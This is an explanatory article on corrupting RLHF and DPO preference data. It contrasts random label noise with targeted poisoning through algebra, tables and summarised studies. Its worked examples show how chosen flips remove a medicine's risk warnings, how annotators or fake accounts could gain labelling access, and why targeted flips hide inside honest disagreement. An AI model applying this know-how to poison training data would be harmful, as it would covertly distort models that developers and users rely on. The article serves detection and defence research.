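# Targeted and untargeted corruption of human feedback, and why the difference matters for detection

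## Preference data, reward models and two kinds of corruption

Developers usually train chat assistants and other language models in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then imitates examples of good answers, and then learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. The best-known method for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements come from people or from other models, and some of them are wrong. An annotator may misread a question or click the wrong answer by accident. An annotator with something to gain may also deliberately choose the worse answer, and only on one subject. These two kinds of error can involve the same number of wrong judgements but produce very different models, and a test that catches one may miss the other.

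### Where comparisons come from

Each training example at this stage is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the preferred answer. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, describe this as the one structure that all public preference datasets share. The datasets otherwise vary widely in subject, origin and size, with between about 10,000 and 300,000 comparisons each.

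Paid annotators supplied many of the early labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chosen by a screening test, to label data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's test interface, with a cap of 200 prompts per user. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Reversing one ranking would therefore put up to 36 wrong labels into the data.

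Preference data also comes from ordinary users. Visitors to LMArena, a public website, vote between two models' answers, and Shen and colleagues trained reward models on votes from the site when the LMSYS group ran it. Feedback datasets for both open and closed models typically come from users "in the wild", according to *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), which leaves room for poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Other datasets need no human judge because language models both write and rank the answers. Many developers collect no data themselves and instead download one of a few public datasets, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection (HH-RLHF) or Stanford Human Preferences, which draws on Reddit replies. A bad label in a popular public dataset can therefore end up in many models.

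### From labels to scores, and from scores to behaviour

Training needs a rule that connects a label to numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

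A reward model is a neural network, normally a language model with a new final layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs such a score. Developers fit it by minimising, on average over all comparisons, the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at zero and 2.13 at −2, so training pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other. The formula treats every label as correct. If somebody flips a comparison by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, the margin changes sign and training pushes the other way. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.12 for a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 2 and 0.88 for the same pair once flipped. A wrong label on a pair that the model had ranked with some confidence therefore initially pushes about seven times as hard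 as a right one, and it takes many right labels to offset it.

In RLHF, the reward model's scores then replace the annotators' judgments. The language model writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this step. A penalty, weighted by a constant β, grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those it started with. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) use the penalty to preserve variety in the output and to keep answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. A wrong label affects the language model only indirectly, by changing the reward model's scores.

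Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a shorter path. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best possible solution to the penalised problem has a known form: the new probability p of an answer is its old probability p₀ times exp(r/β), divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the score gives r = β log(p/p₀) plus a term that is the same for both answers and so drops out of the margin. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

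loss = −log σ(β log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − β log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)))

which contains only the language model's own probabilities. Developers can minimise it directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. A flipped comparison then acts on the language model at once.

### What decides which labels are wrong

Untargeted corruption consists of wrong labels that serve no goal. In the simplest case the errors are random, and Shen and colleagues model them by swapping the two answers in each comparison with the same probability, whatever the comparison is about. In targeted corruption, somebody picks comparisons to corrupt, or writes new ones, to change one behaviour, topic or answer while leaving the rest alone. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) formalise this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, where an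 attacker may flip any set of at most K out of N comparisons, and the attack is targeted when the set is chosen to move training towards a model the attacker has in mind. The two kinds of corruption differ in how the flipped comparisons are selected, so a single flipped comparison looks the same in both.

In an invented example, a developer has 40,000 comparisons, of which 200 concern one medicine. In each of the 200, the preferred answer mentions the medicine's main risk and the rejected answer omits it. One corrupted copy of the dataset has 200 comparisons flipped at random, and another has exactly the 200 about the medicine flipped.

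| | 200 random flips | 200 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate (share of all comparisons corrupted) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flips among the 200 medicine comparisons | about 1 | 200 |
| Flips among the other 39,800 | about 199 | 0 |

After the random flips, about 199 of the 200 medicine comparisons still favour the warning, but none do after the chosen flips. The sizes in this example are realistic. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used about 42,500 comparisons from the Anthropic collection, so a 0.5% poisoning rate meant corrupting 212 of them.

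Developers normally set some comparisons aside, train the reward model on the rest, and count how often it scores the preferred answer higher in the held-out comparisons. The share it gets right across the whole held-out set is its overall accuracy. Accuracy can also be measured on a slice, which is the part of the held-out set that concerns one topic, behaviour or trigger. If the held-out set resembles the training data, the slice about the medicine in the example makes up one in every 200 comparisons.

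Some labelling errors are neither random nor malicious but still follow a pattern. The standard example is a preference for longer answers. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) raises the possibility that annotators rated summaries for completeness and overlooked how well they compressed the text, and proposes checking whether ratings rise with word count. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models had learned to write longer summaries. When they controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, though it stayed near 65% for the larger model. The preference may be partly justified, since a longer summary can be better. Where it is an error, it resembles targeted corruption in that the wrong labels all favour longer answers, so their effects add up,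 whereas the effects of random flips would partly cancel. But it runs through the whole dataset, and the held-out labels usually share it because they come from the same annotators.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out computer security's terms for deliberate corruption. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs until it is of little use. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a small number of inputs the attacker chooses. Backdoor poisoning changes the output only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern such as a particular word. NIST also counts attacks on a whole subpopulation of inputs as targeted poisoning, and flipping every comparison about one medicine is an attack of this type.

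The two vocabularies do not match exactly. An availability attack is malicious, but its wrong labels are spread across all the data, so its effects are closer to those of many random flips than to those in the medicine example. NIST notes that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance metrics, and that an attacker using simple label flipping may need to corrupt a large share of the data. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". NIST drew up these classes for predictive systems such as spam filters and image classifiers, but it also applies the targeted and backdoor types to language models, and names RLHF as a point of entry because RLHF may deliberately gather data from many people.

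### Who could corrupt the data

The weakest attacker can only change labels. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to gain this access: signing on as an annotator through a crowdwork site or an outsourcing firm, bribing existing annotators, opening fake accounts, or infecting users' devices with malware that submits votes in their name. Each takes money or effort, which limits the number of flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) separates label flips from added data because flips can only use comparisons that already exist. If the developer in the example had collected no comparisons about the medicine, a labels-only attacker would have had nothing on the topic to flip.

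Annotators who also write the prompts can do more. Rando and Tramèr point out that in the Anthropic collection, the same person wrote the prompt and picked the better answer. Their hypothetical attacker is such an annotator, who can bring up any subject and put a trigger word into the prompt but cannot write the answers, which come from the model. Users of a deployed chatbot are in much the same position if the developer trains on their ratings. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) controls only prompts and feedback, but can word a prompt so that the model sometimes produces the wanted answer, and then approve it.

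An attacker can corrupt preference data without false labels by choosing which prompts to add votes for. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulated an attempt to raise one model's standing on LMArena by adding votes only in the language in which that model did best against its rivals. The added votes, up to 10,000 or roughly a tenth of the dataset, were copies of real ones, so the selection alone skewed the result. The harm also carries over to later evaluations that reuse the same prompts. Because this attack adds comparisons without changing any labels, a check for mistaken labels would not detect it.

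Someone who can add whole comparisons, including the prompt, both answers and the label, is in the strongest position to corrupt the data. A contributor to a public dataset may be able to do this, and its publisher certainly can. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses both an attacker who adds to an existing dataset and one who writes an entire dataset.

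NIST's account of attacker capabilities describes a restriction called the label limit, under which attackers can submit examples but someone else labels them. NIST's example is malware samples sent to an antivirus firm. With preference data the restriction is often reversed, because outsiders label text that the developer's own model generated.

### Honest disagreement as cover

False labels are harder to spot because honest annotators also disagree. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that many comparisons have no clearly right choice, especially when the two answers are similar, and that labelers disagree a good deal even when they understand the task the same way and try to be consistent.

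Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates for the early datasets of 76% on summaries and 73% on general instructions. The original papers report slightly different figures. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Disagreement persists among better-qualified annotators. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts, each with at least a master's degree, label each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The pairs were hard to judge by design, because the team had kept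 only the two best reports for each question.

People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but one would expect people to be more consistent when their first preference was stronger.

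A rough calculation shows how easily ordinary disagreement can hide corrupted labels. Suppose each annotator departs from the majority view with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − q)² + q², so 73% agreement implies that q is about 16%. In a dataset of 40,000 comparisons with one label each, about 6,400 labels would go against the majority view even if every annotator were honest. The 200 flips in the medicine example would add about 3% to that number.

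However, disagreement among annotators hides flipped labels better on some topics than on others. Lv and colleagues measured agreement by topic with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. A flipped label is therefore easier to detect on a checkable question than on a matter of taste. Labels from models can be even more consistent. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged the same legal answers and a fixed procedure turned their verdicts into preferences. Swapping one judge for another reversed only 1.2% of the pairs. In such data, a second judge would contradict a flipped label far more often than an unflipped one, although judges with the same blind spot would make the same mistakes.

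Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned preferences, because any one of them may simply be an unusual opinion. That seems right when a reviewer looks at labels one at a time, but less clearly so when the reviewer looks together at 200 labels about the same medicine that all favour leaving out the warning.

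## What random label errors do to a reward model

As long as random flips affect fewer than half of the labels, they weaken a reward model's preferences without reversing them. A short calculation shows why. Take two answers, A and B, and let q be the probability that an honest annotator prefers A. Now flip each label with probability p. The recorded label favours A if the annotator chose A and the label survived, or if the annotator chose B and the label flipped, so the new probability is

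q′ = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = ½ + (1 − 2p)(q − ½)

Flipping each label with probability p multiplies the preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2p. This factor is positive for any p below one half, so the answer that was ahead stays ahead. For example, if 80% of the labels favor A before the flips (q = 0.8) and p = 0.3, the share afterward is q′ = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so A's lead shrinks from 80 to 20 down to 62 to 38. At p = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the worse answer leads.

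Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a margin of 1.39 and a 62% preference to a margin of 0.49. Even an answer that every honest annotator would choose gets only 70% of the labels, which is a margin of 0.85. Random flips therefore put a ceiling on the margins and compress the large ones most. (Margins between answers have to add up and the compressed ones don't quite, so training settles on a compromise.)

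The weaker signal also takes more data to detect. The scatter in an average falls with the square root of the number of votes, so a gap that is smaller by a factor of 1 − 2p takes about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many votes to establish. For p = 0.3 that is 1/0.16, or 6.25, so 10,000 labels with 30% flips carry about as much information as 1,600 clean ones. This figure applies to close calls. For a pair with q = 0.8 the factor is closer to nine, because clean votes on such a pair scatter less.

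| Flip rate p | Factor 1 − 2p | An 80% preference becomes | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 74% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 68% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 62% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 56% | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 53% | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | no number is enough |

A reward model is rarely trained on many votes for one pair and has to pool evidence from similar pairs, but much the same arithmetic applies. Im and Li (2025) analysed DPO and related methods mathematically in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They found that when the two classes of example lie close together in the model's internal representation, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2p)², ignoring logarithmic terms.

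### How much accuracy survives

In an early test of this robustness, Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, with the lowest figure coming from Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The team saw little effect until 30–40% of the labels were wrong.

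"Share of peak accuracy" overstates robustness, though, because random guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would keep 71% of that peak. A model that kept 79% would be right 55% of the time, having lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance, while one that kept 95% would have lost less than a fifth. UltraFeedback and the LMSYS votes, at the upper end of the range, were robust, but HH-RLHF with Llama 2 7B probably was not.

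As the flip rate rose, the probabilities that the models gave to the preferred answers gathered around 50%, as expected from the formula. Shen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcome occurs. For models trained on UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flips. This is an improvement only in a narrow sense, because the original model was overconfident and noise made it less so. A model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have a calibration error of zero but be useless, as the team point out in an appendix.

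In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, whose annotators grade each pair of answers on a seven-step scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They corrupted the grades in the training data and scored the resulting Llama 3.1 8B models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public collections of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

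The "25% random" condition replaces a quarter of the grades with uniform draws from the seven-step scale. These draws favour the right answer as often as the wrong one, so replacing a share r of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − r, as flipping about r/2 of them would. The condition is therefore equivalent to flipping about 12.5% of the labels, not 25%.

| Grades replaced at random | Roughly equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
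|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

At the equivalent of 25% flips, the model kept 90% of its RewardBench accuracy and three-quarters of its advantage over chance, which fits with the earlier results. With half the grades replaced, accuracy fell only from 89.7% to 87.8% on safety questions, but from 72.8% to 63.6% on the benchmark's hard chat questions. Differences of a few points mean little, since some scores varied for no obvious reason.

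Afsharrad and colleagues also moved grades up or down by one step, and accuracy barely changed even when they did this to every label. This is weak evidence about flips, because a one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse a preference.

### Why the trained model can suffer anyway

Evidence on the language models themselves looks less reassuring at first. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. A much larger reward model served as the ground truth, which let them set the error rate anywhere from 5% to 50%. They measured how often the ground-truth model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Ten more percentage points of wrong labels could lower this win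 rate by as much as 30 points, so they call it highly sensitive to noise.

But losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only when more than 40% of the labels were wrong. Below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, and training still helped somewhat at 45%. The table of flip rates above may explain this pattern. Raising the flip rate from zero to 10% multiplies the amount of data needed by 1.6, raising it from 30% to 40% quadruples it, and at 50% the labels carry no signal. With a dataset of fixed size, the decline is therefore slow at first and then steepens. If so, Gao and colleagues and Shen and colleagues disagree less than their summaries suggest.

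The flip rate at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the data. Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B to agree or disagree with statements about particular behaviours, at flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy began to fall at a lower flip rate for "desire to remove safety precautions" than for a behaviour whose positive and negative examples lay more than three times as far apart in the model's internal representation. A reward model or language model can therefore stay accurate on one topic while losing accuracy on another at the same flip rate.

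A reward model can still become less useful while keeping most of its accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training comparisons, and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. At 10% flips (about 16,000 comparisons), accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average margin shrank faster, halving at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. By the formula, small margins should halve at 25%.

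Accuracy hides part of the damage because gains and losses cancel out. With 10% of labels flipped, the corrupted reward model ranked 11.3% of the held-out pairs differently from the clean one. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes are on pairs where the held-out label is doubtful. Even so, the two reward models would give a language model different guidance on about one pair in nine, despite having almost the same accuracy.

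The size of the margins also matters, even when accuracy stays the same. The ideal trained model multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(r/β), so with β = 1, a margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by four, while a margin of 0.49 multiplies them by only 1.6. A developer can compensate for uniform shrinkage by lowering β, but this also magnifies the random errors in the scores, which do not shrink with the margins.

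Wu tested the practical effect with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the corrupted reward models chose among them, and the clean reward model scored the chosen answers. The benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose, and it disappeared when the rate reached 50%. But the scores the corrupted reward models gave their chosen answers still rose with N, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

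The flips must have changed the rankings, because merely multiplying every score by 0.4 would leave the same answer on top. This probably happened because 64 answers from one model tend to be similar in quality, so small errors in the scores decide which comes first, and picking the maximum favours answers that the reward model overrates. Held-out comparisons contain more clear-cut pairs, on which errors of that size don't matter. The judge in this test was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, so the experiment measures departure from the clean model's scores and only indirectly from people's preferences.

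Scores learned from noisy labels also depend more on surface features. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped, although the flips were unrelated to length.

### Errors that cluster

Honest mistakes are rarely spread evenly, because people err more on hard or ambiguous prompts. The formula still holds within any group of similar comparisons if p is that group's own error rate, so the average error rate can be misleading. For example, if one comparison in six has a 60% chance of being mislabeled and the rest are labeled correctly, the overall error rate is only 10%, but the labels in that sixth favor the worse answer.

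*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with flips whose probability depended on the length of the answers, using DPO on HH-RLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 63.3% on the original data and 62.3% with 10% random flips. With 10% length-dependent flips, it fell to 51.7%, close to chance. A variant of DPO designed to tolerate label noise did so at 10%, but its accuracy dropped below 50% at 20%. Models learn to use length easily, so errors tied to length can teach a model a false rule, which it then applies to correctly labelled pairs too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise reports that DPO's accuracy and output quality fell quickly as flips increased when the chance of a flip varied with the example.

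Im and Li expect their guarantee, calculated with the average error rate, to extend to uneven noise. That seems safe only when the error rate is unrelated to the content of the comparisons.

Studies disagree on whether errors concentrated on close calls do more harm than random ones. Gao and colleagues simulated random flips and two kinds of noise in which mistakes were more likely the closer the two answers were in quality, and all three did similar harm at equal error rates. Wu found a large difference. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, and the smaller model then ranked 40% of held-out pairs differently from its clean version. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed 23% of the rankings, compared with 20% for random flips.

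Part of the conflict may come from how the two experiments made their errors. On any pair, Gao and colleagues' simulated annotators were never more likely to pick the worse answer than the better one. Wu reversed every close call in the chosen group, which no confused but honest annotator would do. This difference doesn't explain why reversing every clear-cut pair did so little damage, and that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Gao and colleagues' simulation is the closer model of ordinary confusion.

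Honest annotators can also err in a consistent direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two feedback datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was skewed in one direction. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators had erred at random, removing them should have changed few verdicts apart from close ones.

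### How noisy public datasets are

The estimated rate of label errors in public data varies widely between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags probable labelling errors, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of Stanford Human Preferences.

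Nobody checked the flagged items by hand, and the two highest figures are probably too high. Pan and colleagues train their reward models on single answers, and their count of 321,600 items for HH-RLHF is exactly twice the number of training comparisons, so they appear to have split each comparison into one "good" and one "bad" answer. But the preferred answer in a pair may be only the less bad of two poor ones, and a program given only that answer could well flag its "good" label as a mistake.

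Other estimates for HH-RLHF are lower but still substantial. Im and Li cite an estimated error rate of 25–30%. Wu reports that researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time, which by the same rough calculation as before means about 25% of labels go against the majority view. Gao and colleagues collected earlier figures for other data, including 19–37% for crowd workers on a set of general questions, and give the usual range as 20–40%.

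Errors already in the data affect how to interpret the flipping experiments, because they combine with the added flips. Each source of error has a factor of 1 − 2 × its error rate, and the factors multiply. If 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong to begin with, randomly flipping 30% of labels gives a combined factor of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is a total error rate of 40%. Gao and colleagues saw performance fall steeply at that rate, which may be why Shen and colleagues got their worst result on this dataset. The held-out labels also contain errors, and if a quarter of them are wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score only 75%.

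A low estimate doesn't prove that the data is clean either. Wu describes how a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model, went unnoticed for months after release, until somebody inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Annotators are unlikely to notice when a system records their choices wrongly. Wu had 50 people compare answers over 20 trials each. On four of each person's trials, Wu presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 cases.

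Careless and automated work has also been reported on a large scale. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore, Futurism, June 2025) describes an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI, one of the firms through which OpenAI found its InstructGPT labelers. According to internal documents that Inc. obtained, contributors to a programme for training Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024 submitted gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models. A former manager said that a single team had received 800 spammers at once. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The article doesn't establish how much bad data got through, or how much of the work consisted of comparisons.

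Workers who label comparisons by clicking at random are right half the time, so a dataset with a fifth of its labels from them would behave like one with 10% of its labels flipped. But if workers let the same chatbot choose for them, its mistakes would repeat from one worker to the next and would not average out.

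## The same number of flips, random or chosen

A given number of flips can do far more harm when someone chooses them than when they are random, because chosen flips can all push the model in the same direction, while random flips largely cancel out. For one simple kind of model, the size of the difference follows from a few lines of algebra.

### What one flip does to training

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient, which lists how quickly the loss would rise as each parameter increased, sets the direction of each step, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. The gradient for a dataset is the sum of the gradients for its comparisons, so each comparison contributes to the direction of the step.

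In their work on attacks, Yang and colleagues analysed DPO with a log-linear policy ("policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses answers). A fixed program turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers ψ, called features, and the model gives the answer a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ). The product θ·ψ is a weighted sum of the features, and training changes only the weights θ. Let v_i be the features of the preferred answer in comparison i minus those of the rejected one, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. The margin in the DPO loss is then

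z_i = β(θ − θ₀)·v_i

and the comparison's gradient is

with the original label: −β(1 − σ(z_i)) v_i

with the label flipped: +βσ(z_i) v_i

Flipping the label from right to wrong adds βv_i to the gradient. The gradient with either label depends on how confident the model already is, but the difference between the two doesn't. At a margin of 2, for example, the flip changes the gradient from −0.12βv_i to +0.88βv_i. At a margin of zero, it changes the gradient from −0.5βv_i to +0.5βv_i.

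A set of flips therefore adds β times the sum of its v_i to the gradient at every step of training. Two sets with the same sum have the same effect, even if one contains ten times as many flips, and a set whose v_i sum to zero has no effect.

The same holds for reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. In a full language model, a flip's effect has the same form but changes as the parameters change, so an attacker or defender can't calculate it once and rely on it throughout training.

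### How flips add up

Let v̄ be the average of v_i over all N comparisons, which describes what preferred answers have more of than rejected ones. All margins are zero at the start of training, so the clean gradient is −½βNv̄ and training initially moves along v̄. Flipping K comparisons at random adds about βKv̄ to the gradient, because their v_i also average about v̄. This term points directly against the clean gradient, so random flips mainly shrink that gradient, multiplying it by 1 − 2K/N, which is the factor 1 − 2p from the previous section.

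Random flips also have a smaller effect in other directions. A direction here is any combination of features, such as one that measures how favourably an answer treats a particular company. The projection of v_i onto that direction measures how much comparison i rewards the combination. Along a direction at right angles to v̄, the projections average zero. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A random set of K flips then contains roughly equal numbers of positive and negative projections, which mostly cancel, so their sum typically has a size of about √K.

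An attacker can instead flip only comparisons with positive projections. These projections average about 0.8, so the total over K flips is about 0.8K. With 1,000 flips, the total is about 32 if they are random and about 800 if they are chosen.

| Flips | Typical total if random | Total if chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 800 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8,000 | 80 |

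It would take about 640,000 random flips to match the total of 800. The attacker in this example flips any comparison with a positive projection. Choosing the 1,000 largest projections out of 40,000 comparisons instead would raise the total to about 2,300.

The effect of a push of 800 depends on the resistance from the other comparisons, which grows as the weights move in the attacker's direction. With β = 1 and 40,000 comparisons, the resistance grows by roughly 10,000 for each unit of movement, so a push of 800 changes the margin of a typical comparison by about 0.08, and even a push of 2,300 changes it by only 0.23. Neither would reverse an 80% preference, which has a margin of 1.39. Changing a model's behaviour in a direction that affects every comparison therefore takes many flips, even if they are well chosen.

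A narrow direction is much easier to reverse. In the medicine example, suppose one feature records whether an answer mentions the medicine's main risk. In 200 comparisons, the preferred answer has this feature and the rejected one lacks it. In the other 39,800, the two answers don't differ on it. The clean data starts by pushing the feature's weight up with a strength of 100β, half of 200. Two hundred random flips include about one of these 200 comparisons, which reduces the push to about 99β. Two hundred chosen flips change the push by 200β, to −100β. Since no other comparison involves the feature, the model learns to leave out the warning exactly as strongly as it would have learned to include it.

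### An experiment with 48,000 flips

In their later work on defences, Yang and colleagues compared random and chosen flips. They trained a log-linear policy with DPO on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences. Its features came from a small, frozen text model that turns a prompt and answer into 384 numbers. Each corrupted dataset had 48,000 labels flipped, or 30%, and the datasets differed only in which labels were flipped.

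In one condition, the flips were random. In another, they fell on the comparisons with the highest impact, meaning the longest v_i, regardless of direction. In the third, the attacker picked comparisons whose v_i added up, as nearly as possible, to the shift that would make training settle on a target policy. The target was as far from the starting point as the clean policy, but in the opposite direction.

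The team used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each trained policy was from the one trained on clean labels, using 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate answers each. KL divergence is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. It was 0.041 for random flips, 0.155 for the highest-impact flips and 0.289 for the targeted ones. The random figure is an average over ten sets of flips, whose results varied by only about 0.001, while the other two figures each come from a single attack.

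The targeted flips thus produced seven times the divergence of random ones. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights, so the weights probably moved between two and three times as far. This is much less than the ratio of 25 in the worked example, partly because of the poisoning rate. That ratio applies to directions in which random flips cancel. In the clean direction, random flips also add up in proportion to their number. At a rate of 30% they remove 60% of the initial push, which is already a strong attack on everything the model should learn.

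The intermediate result separates the effect of choosing high-impact comparisons from the effect of aiming at a target. An attacker who flips the highest-impact comparisons has no particular target, so the rise from 0.041 to 0.155 comes from choosing comparisons with more impact. Only 42% of the targeted attack's flips were among the 30% of comparisons with the highest impact, yet it did nearly twice as much damage as the highest-impact attack by the same measure.

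There are several reasons not to apply these numbers to a real chatbot. The policy wrote no text and only chose among existing answers by weighting 384 fixed features. In 35,256 comparisons, more than a fifth of the total, the two answers had identical features, so flipping the label did nothing. The text model read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and answer combined, so a long prompt may have left no room for the answer. The attacker knew the features, the starting weights and all the clean labels. Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test, not an estimate of what attackers do.

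The experiment's target was also broad, since a mirror image of the clean policy differs from it on almost every subject. Targeted corruption in practice would usually aim to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. The experiment shows what choosing the flips adds when the goal is broad, but it doesn't test narrow goals, for which the algebra suggests the choice matters most.

A broad goal is also hard to reach with fewer flips. In a second experiment, the team ran the same kind of attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the chosen comparisons produced most of the required shift, missing it by 10–17%. With 5% flipped, or 300 comparisons, they missed it by 67–70%. On Stanford Human Preferences the divergence fell from 0.110 to 0.015 between these two rates. (These figures come from two candidate answers per prompt and are not comparable with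 the earlier ones.)

### Why a correction for random noise backfires

If a developer knows that a certain share of labels is wrong, it seems natural to correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by combining the loss for each label with the loss for its opposite. For a flip rate p,

corrected loss = [(1 − p) × loss with the label as recorded − p × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2p)

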